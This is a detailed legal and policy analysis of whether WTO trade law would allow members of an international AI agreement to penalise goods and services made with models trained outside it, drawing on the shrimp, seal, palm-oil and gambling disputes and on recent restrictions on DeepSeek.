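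In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the Appellate Body found that the law met the first requirement. It held that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the United States had a sufficient connection to the species concerned because they migrated through American waters. It also abandoned the main reason for the 1994 tuna ruling, holding that a law could still qualify for an exception if it made market access depend on the exporting country's policies.

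The United States still lost because of how it had applied the law. Officials required every country to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever the local conditions. They negotiated a treaty to protect sea turtles with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the Asian complainants. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to adapt, while others had four months. Countries that failed certification received no formal reasons and could not appeal.

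The Appellate Body also objected that the United States refused shrimp caught in the waters of an uncertified country even when the trawler had used the approved device. It found this hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles.

The United States revised its guidelines instead of repealing the law. Countries could now qualify with a different programme if it was as effective as the American one, and shrimp caught with the device could enter from uncertified countries. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude a treaty before it could restrict imports. The Appellate Body disagreed in its second report on the dispute (2001). It required serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate, but reasoned that requiring a completed treaty would give every country a veto.

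### Models trained in uncertified states

The objection to refusing turtle-safe shrimp is directly relevant to a ban based on where a developer trained a model. The model in the earlier example was small enough that MIRI's draft allows it without approval. If members refused a valve because its designer had used that model, they would be excluding a product whose maker had done nothing the agreement prohibits, just as shrimp caught with the turtle-safe device were refused because of where the trawler had fished.

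A ban limited to non-compliant models would fit the agreement's purpose better and would be easier to defend, though harder to enforce.

Members could reply that country-wide certification makes more sense for AI than for shrimp. An inspector can examine a shrimp net, but can learn little from a small declared training run about a secret one in the next data centre. If a government does not let inspectors in, outsiders may be unable to tell a compliant model from a non-compliant one. On this argument, conditions in certified and uncertified states differ, so treating those states differently is not arbitrary.

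The argument is reasonable, but it justifies caution more than an absolute refusal. Howse (2002), in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, devotes a section to the choice between certifying countries and certifying shipments, which an AI agreement also faces. Members' rule would be easier to defend under trade law if, like the revised American guidelines, it let an exporter in an uncertified state prove that it had used a permitted model. For shrimp from uncertified countries, the American procedure also requires a signature from an official of the exporting country. An AI agreement should avoid that requirement where it can, because a hostile government could refuse to sign for a compliant firm.

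This exemption would weaken the pressure on governments to join, but some of that pressure is legally risky anyway. If the agreement's declared purpose is safer AI training, members would struggle to justify refusing safe firms' goods to press governments to sign.

The shrimp rulings also have lessons for the proposed International AI Organization. It should accept different systems of oversight that achieve the same result, give all countries similar time to adapt, publish its reasons, and let states appeal failed assessments. Members would need to offer comparable negotiations to all the states whose exports they restrict, but no single state could block the agreement by refusing.

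### Whether refusing the valve protects anyone

The exception in the turtle case required only that the law relate to conserving natural resources. An AI agreement would probably have to rely on the exception for human life and health, which requires a measure to be necessary. According to Trager and colleagues, the test for necessity depends on how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to that aim, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

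They are probably right that the first is easily met. Preventing mass deaths is an aim of the highest importance. Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause such deaths, but the Appellate Body held in the asbestos case that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Members would still have to explain how the training they prohibit could lead to the harm they fear.

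The valve ban's contribution is much less certain. The valve factory paid $200 a year for its outside model. If 10,000 such factories cancelled their subscriptions, the developer would lose $2 million a year, while training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million. If the factories had downloaded the model for free, the developer would lose nothing. Large service contracts might matter more, but they are not imports of machine parts.

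A ban can also contribute to its objective by persuading governments to join the agreement. In 2007, ruling on Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that some measures take time to work and that a government may support its case with projections or qualitative reasoning. Members could likewise cite evidence from the Montreal Protocol or Nordhaus's model. But South Korea may have joined the Protocol for other reasons, and Nordhaus modelled a uniform duty, so neither is strong evidence that a ban on AI-designed valves would persuade governments to join.

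A total ban is also about as restrictive as a trade measure can be, and the complaining government could suggest several alternatives. Members might refuse access to the outside model, which would affect its developer more directly without restricting trade in valves. They might withhold chips, or admit valves from factories that passed an audit. The government defending the ban can reject an alternative that would protect its people less or that it could not reasonably carry out, but it would have to show this for each plausible suggestion.

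Trager and colleagues expect trade rules to permit their controls as long as they are "effective at mitigating risks from AI". Their argument depends mostly on that condition. A ban on a talking toy containing a dangerous model could be allowed because it would keep the danger out of homes. Chip controls could be allowed because training requires chips. A ban on valves made with AI trained outside the agreement has a much weaker connection to the harm, and the connection would be weaker still because officials could not detect most violations.

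### Seals, morals and palm oil

Members could argue instead that the ban protects public morals, another of the purposes in Article XX. The EU used this argument to defend its 2009 ban on the sale of seal products, which it adopted because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel. The EU ban exempted products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway complained that almost all seal products from Greenland qualified for the exemption while most of theirs did not.

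In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals, even though buying the products endangers nobody. The EU lost only because of the exemption for indigenous hunts, which was so vague that commercial hunters could exploit it and had done little to help Canadian Inuit sell their products. The EU amended the exemption and kept the ban.

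An AI coalition could argue that its citizens consider it wrong to reward reckless AI development by buying the results. It would need evidence that people hold this view and a rule that consistently reflects it. If members let their own factories use AI trained outside the agreement, or exempted aircraft because airlines complained, the moral argument would be hard to believe.

The argument would also be weak for a uniform duty. The United States defended its 2018 duties on Chinese goods partly as a way to protect public morals against the theft of technology. In 2020 a panel rejected the defence because the United States had not adequately explained how duties on the selected goods served that aim. A duty on coffee meant to discourage AI training would have the same problem.

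Two recent disputes over palm oil confirm that indirect effects can still be a good reason for restricting a product. Growing palm oil for fuel may push food crops onto forests or peatland, which releases carbon dioxide. The EU classed a fuel crop as high-risk if more than 10 per cent of its recent expansion was onto such land. Palm oil was the only crop in that class, and the EU limited how much palm-based fuel could count towards its renewable energy targets, with the limit falling to zero by 2030.

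Malaysia and Indonesia complained, and the panels reported in 2024 and 2025. The panels treated palm-based biodiesel as a "like" product to biodiesel from rapeseed and soybean, but accepted the EU's aim of limiting emissions abroad. According to *Biofuelling up the palm oil disputes and their first encounter*, the panels relied on international climate law to find a sufficient connection between the EU and those emissions. This reasoning would help an AI coalition, whose members also fear harm that could start in one country and reach all the others.

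The panels did find that the EU discriminated in how it ran the scheme, including how it handled data and certified low-risk palm oil, but they left the high-risk classification in place. Argus Media reports that the panel in Indonesia's case also objected to a French tax that applied to palm-based fuel but not to fuel from French-grown crops, and to the EU's failure to notify other governments and invite comments.

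The valve is less directly linked to the danger from AI training than palm oil is to deforestation. Each extra tonne of palm-based fuel can add to the demand for land, but designing another valve with an existing model does not require more training. The EU could also estimate palm oil's effect from data on crops and deforestation. Members of an AI agreement would have to show how valve sales influence future training runs, and nobody has comparable data for that.

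### The security exception

Trager and colleagues also rely on the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The appendix quotes these words but does not discuss the conditions that follow. The action must concern nuclear materials, the arms trade or supplies for armed forces, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers obligations under the United Nations Charter.

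In 2019 a panel decided that panels can review a government's security claim, which several governments had disputed for decades. It found that a government has wide freedom to identify its security interests and choose its response, but that a panel can determine whether an emergency exists and whether the response has a plausible connection to it. By the end of 2022, other panels had applied the security exception to several more disputes.

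| Year | Measure | Did the panel find an emergency? | Outcome of the security defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes, because of the conflict that began in 2014 | Succeeded |
| 2020 | Saudi measures that denied a Qatari broadcaster legal help, and failure to prosecute pirates of its programmes | Yes, because Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar | Succeeded on legal help, failed on piracy |
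| 2022 | American duties on steel and aluminium | No | Failed |
| 2022 | American requirement to label Hong Kong goods as Chinese | No | Failed |

The steel panels did not accept that worldwide overproduction of steel was an emergency in international relations. The panel in the Hong Kong case required something close to a breakdown in relations between governments. Competition over AI would probably not meet that standard while the rivals still traded normally and held summits. The agreement between the United States and China to discuss AI and warn each other of incidents would make it harder for either to claim an emergency over the other's models.

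A crisis could change this quickly. If a government discovered that a rival was secretly training a model capable of disabling its nuclear forces, relations might well approach a breakdown. A panel would then probably accept restrictions on the rival's chips and AI services. It might not accept the valve ban, because a member would at least have to explain how excluding valves reduced the military danger. Saudi Arabia lost on piracy, despite the emergency, because failing to prosecute pirates had no plausible connection to its security.

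The clause on the United Nations would give members the clearest protection. If the Security Council required all states to restrict trade with a country that trained prohibited models, WTO countries could comply even where the GATT would otherwise forbid it. But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto such a decision, so the clause is unlikely to help against the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.

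The United States rejects the 2019 interpretation and says each government judges its own security needs. If it joined the AI agreement, it would probably defend the ban on those grounds and ignore any panel ruling against it. Other members might find this convenient at first, but non-members could use the same reasoning to retaliate.

### Rules on technical barriers

A separate WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governs compulsory product rules such as safety standards. Trager and colleagues say their measures would be "legitimate technical trade barriers" under this treaty, because a government may use such rules to protect safety and national security. They assume the treaty covers the ban.

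The treaty covers documents that set out "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". That clearly includes a rule on sterilising surgical instruments, since sterilisation affects the instrument, but probably not a rule about the country where the valve's design software was trained. In the seal dispute, the Appellate Body decided that the identity of the hunter and the purpose of the hunt were not product characteristics. It said that a production method must have a sufficient connection to a product's characteristics, but did not settle how close.

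Members would accept an identical valve designed with a certified state's model, so their objection is to where the model was trained, which has no effect on the metal. They could argue that a design model, unlike a hunter's identity, is related to the product because it determines the valve's shape, but they don't object to the shape.

Labels are different because the treaty's definition covers labelling requirements for a production method even when the method has no link to the product's characteristics. One long dispute over such a requirement concerned an American law that let sellers call tuna "dolphin-safe" only if it met certain conditions, which excluded tuna caught by encircling dolphins. Mexico could still sell its tuna without the label, but many American buyers wanted the label.

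In 2012 the Appellate Body decided that the treaty covered the label, because the law prohibited sellers from making any other claim about dolphins. The United States lost because its rules were strict about encircling dolphins, the method Mexican crews used, but lax about methods that killed dolphins in other fisheries. An arbitrator later allowed Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year. The United States tightened its rules for other fisheries, and the Appellate Body approved the revised label in December 2018.

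A compulsory label on valves designed with outside models would therefore fall under the treaty even if a ban did not. Members would have to apply it according to the actual risk. If they required the label for valves designed with small outside models but not for those designed with a member's much larger secret one, Mexico's argument would apply.

Trager and colleagues suggest that their International AI Organization could set the standards. This would help legally, because under the treaty a rule based on a relevant international standard is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily. However, the body that sets the standard must be open to other countries. In the tuna-label case, Mexico relied on the standard of an international dolphin programme, but the Appellate Body refused to treat it as an international standard because other countries could join the programme only by invitation.

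An AI organization that a few governments founded and opened to others by invitation would fail for the same reason, because it would have to let all WTO countries join on equal terms. Even if it did, the presumption would not excuse discrimination, and it would not apply to the valve ban if the ban fell outside the treaty. The palm-oil disputes do not settle whether the treaty covers such a ban, because the EU's rule concerned the crop in the fuel, not a process that leaves no trace in the product.

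### What members can agree among themselves

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. A country that joins the AI agreement would therefore still owe its WTO obligations to any WTO member outside the agreement. Countries in the agreement could promise not to bring WTO complaints about one another's bans, but that promise would not stop China or Brazil from complaining if they stayed out.

An AI treaty could still support their defence. It would be evidence that many governments took the danger seriously, that members had tried to negotiate, and that the rules were not invented to protect one country's valve-makers. The Appellate Body cited a treaty on endangered species when it decided that sea turtles were an exhaustible natural resource. A narrow treaty among rich importers would carry less weight than one that most countries had joined.

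Members of an AI agreement that exempted each other from trade penalties would need to show that the exempted states had safer AI, not merely that they had signed. In the tyre dispute, Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because discarded tyres caused fires and gave mosquitoes a place to breed. It exempted its neighbours in the Mercosur trade bloc after the bloc's tribunal ruled against it. The Appellate Body accepted the health argument for the ban but rejected the exemption, because complying with the tribunal's ruling had nothing to do with fires or mosquitoes.

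The most secure legal solution is a waiver, by which WTO countries suspend one of their rules. They did this in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme for certifying that rough diamonds have not financed rebel groups. Participants could then ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO countries, but in practice they decide by consensus. Unlike the diamond waiver, which covered one product with few producers, an AI waiver could affect almost any good or service, and the countries it penalised would have strong reason to object.

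The Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with countries that haven't joined it, but no government has challenged those restrictions in a WTO dispute. The disputes over shrimp, tuna and palm oil all concerned laws adopted by a single government or the EU, so there is no direct precedent for a trade ban required by a large environmental or technology treaty.

### Rulings without an appeal court

A legal victory has been less valuable since December 2019, when the terms of two of the Appellate Body's last three members ended, leaving it without the three members it needs to hear an appeal. The United States had blocked new appointments, complaining that the body exceeded its powers. It blocked them for the hundredth time in September 2026, according to *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026).

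Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can now appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The panel's report then cannot become binding, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. Governments have done this 25 times, including four times in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States appealed both of its 2022 defeats in security cases. In February 2026 it also appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Even the EU, which campaigns to restore the Appellate Body, appealed a ruling on biodiesel duties in 2025, according to the WTO's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025).

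Some governments have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which participants agree to send appeals against one another to arbitrators and accept the result. It has 61 participants and has resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China, Brazil and the EU belong to it, but the United States does not.

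The outcome of a complaint about the valve ban would therefore depend heavily on who brought it against whom. If China complained about the EU's ban, both would be bound by a final ruling. If China complained about an identical American ban, the United States could appeal a loss to the court that has no judges. The EU passed a law in 2021 that lets it retaliate in such cases without the WTO's permission, but a small exporter that retaliated against the United States would mostly hurt itself.

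Governments have still brought 55 new disputes to the WTO since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In July 2026 Russia requested a panel on the EU's carbon border charge, and the EU objected, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). A country can delay a panel this way only once.

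A government that loses a WTO case and does not appeal has to comply, but it can do so slowly. Indonesia first complained about the EU's palm-oil rules in December 2019. Neither side appealed the panel's report, according to Indonesia at Melbourne, and WTO members adopted it in early 2025. In March 2026 Indonesia asked for permission to retaliate, arguing that the EU had not complied. The EU objected to the amount and requested arbitration (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026). It amended its rules on 10 April (EEAS, *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting of 21 April*, 2026), but the two sides were still arguing over retaliation in May.

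WTO remedies generally apply only to the future, so a winning government cannot recover sales that its exporters lost during the case. If a case took as long as the palm-oil dispute, members could exclude the valve for more than six years before having to change an unlawful rule. They might then need to change only the rule's details, as the United States did with its shrimp rule and the EU did with its seal rule.

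Unadopted reports also provide less guidance. The EU chose not to appeal a ruling on fatty-acid duties, but said the panel's reasoning should not count as "precedent", according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 28 August 2026* (2026). Without an appeal court to settle disagreements between panels, a lawyer advising an AI coalition can't be sure the next panel will follow the shrimp rulings, the seal ruling or the 2019 approach to security.

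Reform is unlikely to resolve this soon. Trade ministers failed to reach consensus on several major issues in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. Two months later the new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body said he planned to restart the delayed negotiations on settling disputes, Kanth (2026) reports in *DSB chair moves to restart DSS reform talks, amid US block on AB*. According to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), the talks had produced many ideas by late October but little prospect of agreement. Any reform would need the consent of the United States, which could be defending an AI trade ban, or of China, which could be challenging one.

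## Penalties on services supplied online

Services supplied online, such as a translation sent by email, don't pass through customs as goods do. The seller may also be in a third country. If an Indian firm uses a model trained in China to write code for a company in a member state, a rule aimed at Chinese exports would not cover the sale.

Trade in services supplied online is large. India alone exported $328 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, 18 per cent more than the year before, according to WTO figures that Ambey (2026) reports in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*.

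### Who could stop a service

Services supplied online don't pass through customs, so members would have to rely on regulators, internet companies, banks and buyers. The table compares what each could do about a chatbot sold from abroad, a translation that a foreign agency made with an outside model, and a copy of the model that someone downloads and runs in a member state.

| Lever | Who operates it | Chatbot | Translation | Downloaded copy |
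|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Industry regulators | Covered | Covered if the licence extends to the agency's tools | Covered only at licensed firms |
| Blocking | Internet providers | Covered, but users can get round it | Missed | Missed |
| App-store removal | Apple and Google | New downloads of the app only | Missed | Missed |
| Payment restrictions | Banks and card companies | Paid subscriptions only | Covered only if officials have listed the agency | Missed |
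| Public-purchasing ban | Government buyers | Covered for government use | Covered if contractors disclose their tools | Covered on government systems |
| Duty on the buyer | Tax authorities | Paid subscriptions only | Covered if the buyer knows which tools the agency used | Missed |

China already combines licensing with blocking. Its 2023 rules require chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment, and they let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. Licensing suits professions that already need a licence, such as medicine and banking. In most countries anyone can work as a translator, so members would have to create a licence and appoint someone to enforce it.

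Governments can easily order a block, but users can evade it by hiding their location with a virtual private network, as GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* points out. A block also doesn't affect the translation agency, which uses the model in its own country and sends only the finished text.

A 2006 United States law prohibited gambling companies from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and led to rules requiring banks and card companies to block them. PartyGaming, a leading poker company, left the American market and lost more than half of its stock-market value in a day. Other companies stayed, and in 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of three poker sites with disguising payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. A translation agency using a model trained outside the agreement would not need to disguise its payments, because its invoices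 look the same whichever model it uses.

Many countries already require the buyer to report the tax on imported services. When a business in the EU buys a service from abroad, it usually declares the value-added tax (VAT) on its own return. Members of the agreement could add a line to that return for a duty on services made with models trained outside it. But the buyer would have to ask which models the seller used, and could avoid the duty by not asking.

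### What governments have done about DeepSeek

Governments have tried several of these measures on DeepSeek since its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Data-protection authorities acted first. By the end of that month the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, where officials wanted to know what personal data it collected and whether the company kept it in China, according to Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?*.

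South Korea halted new downloads in February, also over privacy. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The halt led the company to change its behaviour, but revising a privacy policy is a small concession. An AI agreement would require a developer to give up large training runs, or its government to accept inspectors.

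Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful content in June 2025, leaving the two American companies to decide whether to remove it.

Other governments restricted only their own staff. Australia prohibited the "access, use or installation" of DeepSeek on government devices, according to Silicon UK's *Australia Bans China’s DeepSeek On Government Devices*. The Czech Republic barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's services in July 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). In the United States, a Pentagon agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and several states also restricted it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts*. Texas expanded its list of prohibited Chinese technology in January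 2026, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026).

The broadest measure is an order that the US Department of Homeland Security issued on 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. It relies on a 2018 law that lets the department exclude risky suppliers from the government's information technology. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and must remove both from their systems. Agencies had 60 days to request exceptions for mission-critical needs or the national interest, NDTV Profit reports. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders, but the civilian one covers more products, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

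The civilian order also requires contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied such products to the government or used them to carry out a contract, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). They must report anything they find within three business days, and they may not use DeepSeek on civilian contracts in future. A consultancy could therefore breach its contract by drafting a report with DeepSeek, even if its staff would have written exactly the same words. Of the measures described here, the order comes closest to an output penalty on services, though it depends on contractors investigating themselves.

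The department feared that Chinese authorities could obtain sensitive American data and that flaws in DeepSeek's software would expose users to attack. Its reasons did not include how DeepSeek trained its models.

The difference matters for downloaded copies, which need not send data to China. The Czech cybersecurity agency excluded DeepSeek's open models from its warning if they run entirely on local machines and nobody has hidden their code. The American civilian order appears to cover local copies on agency systems, and its wording on other companies' products would probably also cover R1 1776, Perplexity's adaptation of DeepSeek-R1. But The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not ban private use. DeepSeek's models are still widely available in the United States and mostly free, according to Boston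 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

So far, the only evidence of wider effects is predictions. Experts cited in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the order to affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose. Experts cited in Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, expect it to raise AI costs without limiting Chinese models' global reach. The first prediction is most plausible for companies that sell to the government, because maintaining two sets of software is expensive.

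China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised to take "all necessary measures" if the order caused substantive harm. A week earlier, China had proposed its own export restrictions on certain advanced AI models, Boston 25 News reports. If China did not export its best models, translators and programmers in other countries would have fewer models from outside the agreement to use, whatever the agreement's members did.

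### What each country has promised

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which took effect with the WTO in 1995, covers these penalties when they affect private trade. It distinguishes four ways of supplying a service. A translation agency, for example, can email the text from abroad, serve a customer who travels to it, open a branch in the customer's country, or send a translator there. Most AI services are supplied in the first way, known as cross-border supply.

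Each WTO country has a schedule listing the service sectors it has opened and the ways of supply it accepts in each. In those sectors it owes foreign suppliers market access, so it cannot limit the number of suppliers or the volume of business. It also owes them national treatment, so it cannot treat them worse than similar domestic suppliers. A country can attach conditions to either commitment. If it has made no commitments on translation, for example, it owes foreign translation suppliers neither market access nor national treatment.

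Most-favoured-nation treatment, by contrast, applies whether or not a country has opened the sector. A government must give equal treatment to like services and suppliers from all WTO countries, apart from exemptions it listed when it joined. A rule that admits translations only from certified states would therefore face a challenge even in a sector the importing country never opened.

In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body decided that China's promise on distributing sound recordings extended to music sent over the internet. A promise from the 1990s about "data processing" may similarly cover a chatbot.

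Whether two services are "like" depends mainly on whether they compete. Two equally good translations compete even if one agency used an outside model and the other a permitted one, so a panel would probably treat them as "like". Buyers may care more about a translator's tools than about a valve-maker's, since a bank might refuse to let anyone send its documents to a server in China. That would help to distinguish an agency that uses DeepSeek online from one that uses a permitted model, but it would not help if the agency ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek in its own office.

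A 2016 ruling offers members some help. Argentina imposed tougher tax and financial rules on services from countries that did not share tax information with it, and Panama complained. The panel presumed that services from the two groups of countries were "like" because the rules distinguished between countries. The Appellate Body overturned this finding because the distinction also depended on whether Argentina could obtain tax information, and Panama's discrimination claims then failed. Members could argue that certified and uncertified states likewise differ in whether outsiders can check their AI training. But the ruling rejected only the presumption, and a panel that properly compared the two translations could still find them "like".

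The GATS also lets a government recognise licences and certificates from particular countries, as long as it gives other countries an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too. Jurisdictional certification fits this rule well if any state can apply.

Limits on public purchasing are the easiest penalties to defend, because the rules on market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment do not apply to services that a government buys for its own use rather than for commercial resale. A separate WTO agreement on government procurement limits discrimination, but it protects only suppliers from countries that have signed it, and only for the purchases those countries have listed.

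### The online gambling ruling

The leading case on banning an online service began in 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws against taking bets across borders by phone or internet. In 2005 the Appellate Body decided that "other recreational services" in the American schedule of commitments covered gambling, although the United States said it had never meant to open its gambling market. The Appellate Body treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which broke the promise of market access.

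If a member had opened computer services without conditions, a ban on outside chatbots could fail in the same way. The translation case is less clear, because the agency could still sell translations made with other models. Members would argue that the ban regulates how translators work rather than limiting how many may sell.

The United States then relied on the exception for public morals and public order, citing money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. The Appellate Body accepted that the laws were necessary for those purposes. It also rejected the panel's view that the United States should have negotiated with Antigua first. The defence still failed, because another American law appeared to let domestic companies, but not foreign ones, take bets on horse races online.

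Members of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by refusing translations from abroad while their own agencies used downloaded outside models. The GATS allows the public-order exception only for a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A risk of mass deaths would meet that test more easily than the risks of poker do, but refusing translations would be as weakly connected to that risk as refusing valves. The GATS also has exceptions for health and security, much like those for goods.

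The United States did not repeal its gambling laws. In 2007 arbitrators set Antigua's permitted retaliation at $21 million a year, compared with the $3.4 billion it had requested, and allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. The United States also began withdrawing its promise on gambling, which the GATS permits if a country negotiates compensation with those affected. Members could withdraw their promises on AI services before introducing a penalty, but they would have to compensate the countries whose firms lost business, and most-favoured-nation treatment would still apply.

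### Duties after the moratorium

From 1998, WTO countries repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". The moratorium expired on 30 March 2026, when the ministerial conference in Cameroon failed to renew it, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). In the American account, USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 WTO countries supported. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports that those two governments had wanted the usual two-year extension. The General Council has since met without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. In July, Ambey found little sign that governments were rushing to impose duties.

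The expiry changes less for an AI duty than it might seem. Jose notes that the moratorium was a political declaration outside the WTO's enforceable agreements, so no country could have brought a case solely for breaking it. Its scope was also disputed. Some developing countries thought it covered only the signal, which would have allowed a duty on the value of the translation sent. Others thought it covered the content too. The EU maintained that services are not subject to customs duties at all.

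The GATS still applies. A duty only on AI services from countries outside the AI agreement would conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule if those services were "like" services from member countries. A duty on all foreign AI services could violate the national treatment rule in sectors that the importing country had opened. Calling the charge a tax would not avoid either problem.

Some countries have also replaced the moratorium with promises to one another. On 28 March 2026, 67 WTO countries adopted interim arrangements to bring an agreement on electronic commerce into effect among themselves. The agreement is expected to ban these duties permanently, on content as well as signals. A group of 23 countries made a similar promise from 8 May. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that those four countries questioned the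 first agreement's status in the WTO, while China and Singapore defended the interim arrangements. If a member of the AI agreement and a non-member had joined the same group, the member could charge a duty on the other's AI services only by breaking its promise or finding an exception.

American trade deals may be a bigger obstacle. Jose cites an analysis of deals with nine partners in which the United States threatened higher tariffs on other trade to seek promises about digital services. The promises included equal treatment for American digital products and, in several deals, a permanent ban on duties. If the United States stayed outside an AI agreement, a partner that penalised American AI services could face tariffs on its cars or clothing. Jose adds that some of the deals may lack the exceptions trade agreements usually contain.

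No one has shown how to collect a duty on services supplied online. Officials would have to identify the service, value it, decide when it was imported and determine its origin. Indonesia is the only WTO country known to have created a customs category for software and other digital goods sent electronically. It created the category in 2018 with a duty rate of zero, and has since promised the United States that it will abolish the category. The African Continental Free Trade Area's protocol on digital trade gives duty-free treatment to digital products that meet rules of origin, so it may produce a usable method. An AI duty would need a further step, because it would depend on the origin of the model used to produce the service.

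VAT is easier to collect than customs duties. An OECD study found that it could largely replace lost customs revenue, according to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026). But VAT raises money efficiently because it treats domestic and foreign services alike, and a penalty has to treat them differently.

### Demands for source code

Some trade agreements also limit what inspectors can demand. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, forbids governments to require access to source code (the instructions that programmers write) as a condition of selling software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects both source code and the algorithms expressed in it.

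The North American agreement lets a regulator or court demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. A member could probably use this exception to investigate a model it suspected of breaking the limits. Requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before selling anything would be much harder to justify. These clauses protect only companies from countries that have signed the same agreement, so a member with no such agreement with China could demand whatever it liked from a Chinese developer.

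Inspectors could also ask for evidence the clauses do not clearly protect. A model's weights are numbers rather than written instructions, and records of computing power, training data and earlier models are not source code. But repeating parts of a training run, as Shavit proposed, would require the training program, which is source code. None of this helps with the translation agency, which has probably never seen the code of the model it uses.

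### A hospital's scans

Suppose a public hospital in a member state sends 40,000 chest scans a year to a firm abroad and pays $12 a reading. An AI model trained outside the agreement marks suspicious areas, and the firm's radiologists check them and write the reports. The cheapest domestic supplier charges $20 a reading.

Blocking the developer's website in the member state would achieve nothing, because the firm uses the model outside that state. Certifying states might not help either, since a firm in a certified state could still use a model trained outside the agreement.

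The health regulator has a better chance of learning where a model was trained. The EU's regulation on medical devices, for example, already covers devices used from abroad to provide online diagnostic services to customers in the EU. A manufacturer has to document how it developed diagnostic software, so the regulator could also ask where the model was trained. The hospital could name a permitted model in its contract, demand the provider's logs and reserve the right to audit. It would then know far more about which model was used than someone buying a translation would, though a radiologist could still privately consult another model.

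A 25 per cent duty would add $3 to each reading, or $120,000 a year. If the hospital paid it, the foreign firm would still be $5 a scan cheaper than the domestic one, so the hospital would have little reason to change suppliers. The duty would mainly move public money from the hospital to the treasury. If the firm paid the duty instead, and a permitted model cost it $1 more per scan, it would gain by switching to that model once its chance of getting caught exceeded one in three.

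The main GATS rules probably do not apply to the hospital's purchases if it is public and treats patients without charging commercially. Most-favoured-nation treatment does apply if the hospital is a private business. Market access and national treatment would then depend on whether the country had opened its market to medical services supplied from abroad, and many countries have not.

In a dispute the member would probably rely on the exception for human health, and the firm's government could reply that the ban itself harms patients' health. Suppose the firm reads 40,000 scans a year, of which 400 show a cancer. If it finds 92 per cent of the cancers (368) with the outside model but 90 per cent (360) with the best permitted one, the ban would leave eight more patients undiagnosed each year. If the firm pays the model's developer 50 cents a scan, the ban would cost the developer $20,000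 a year.

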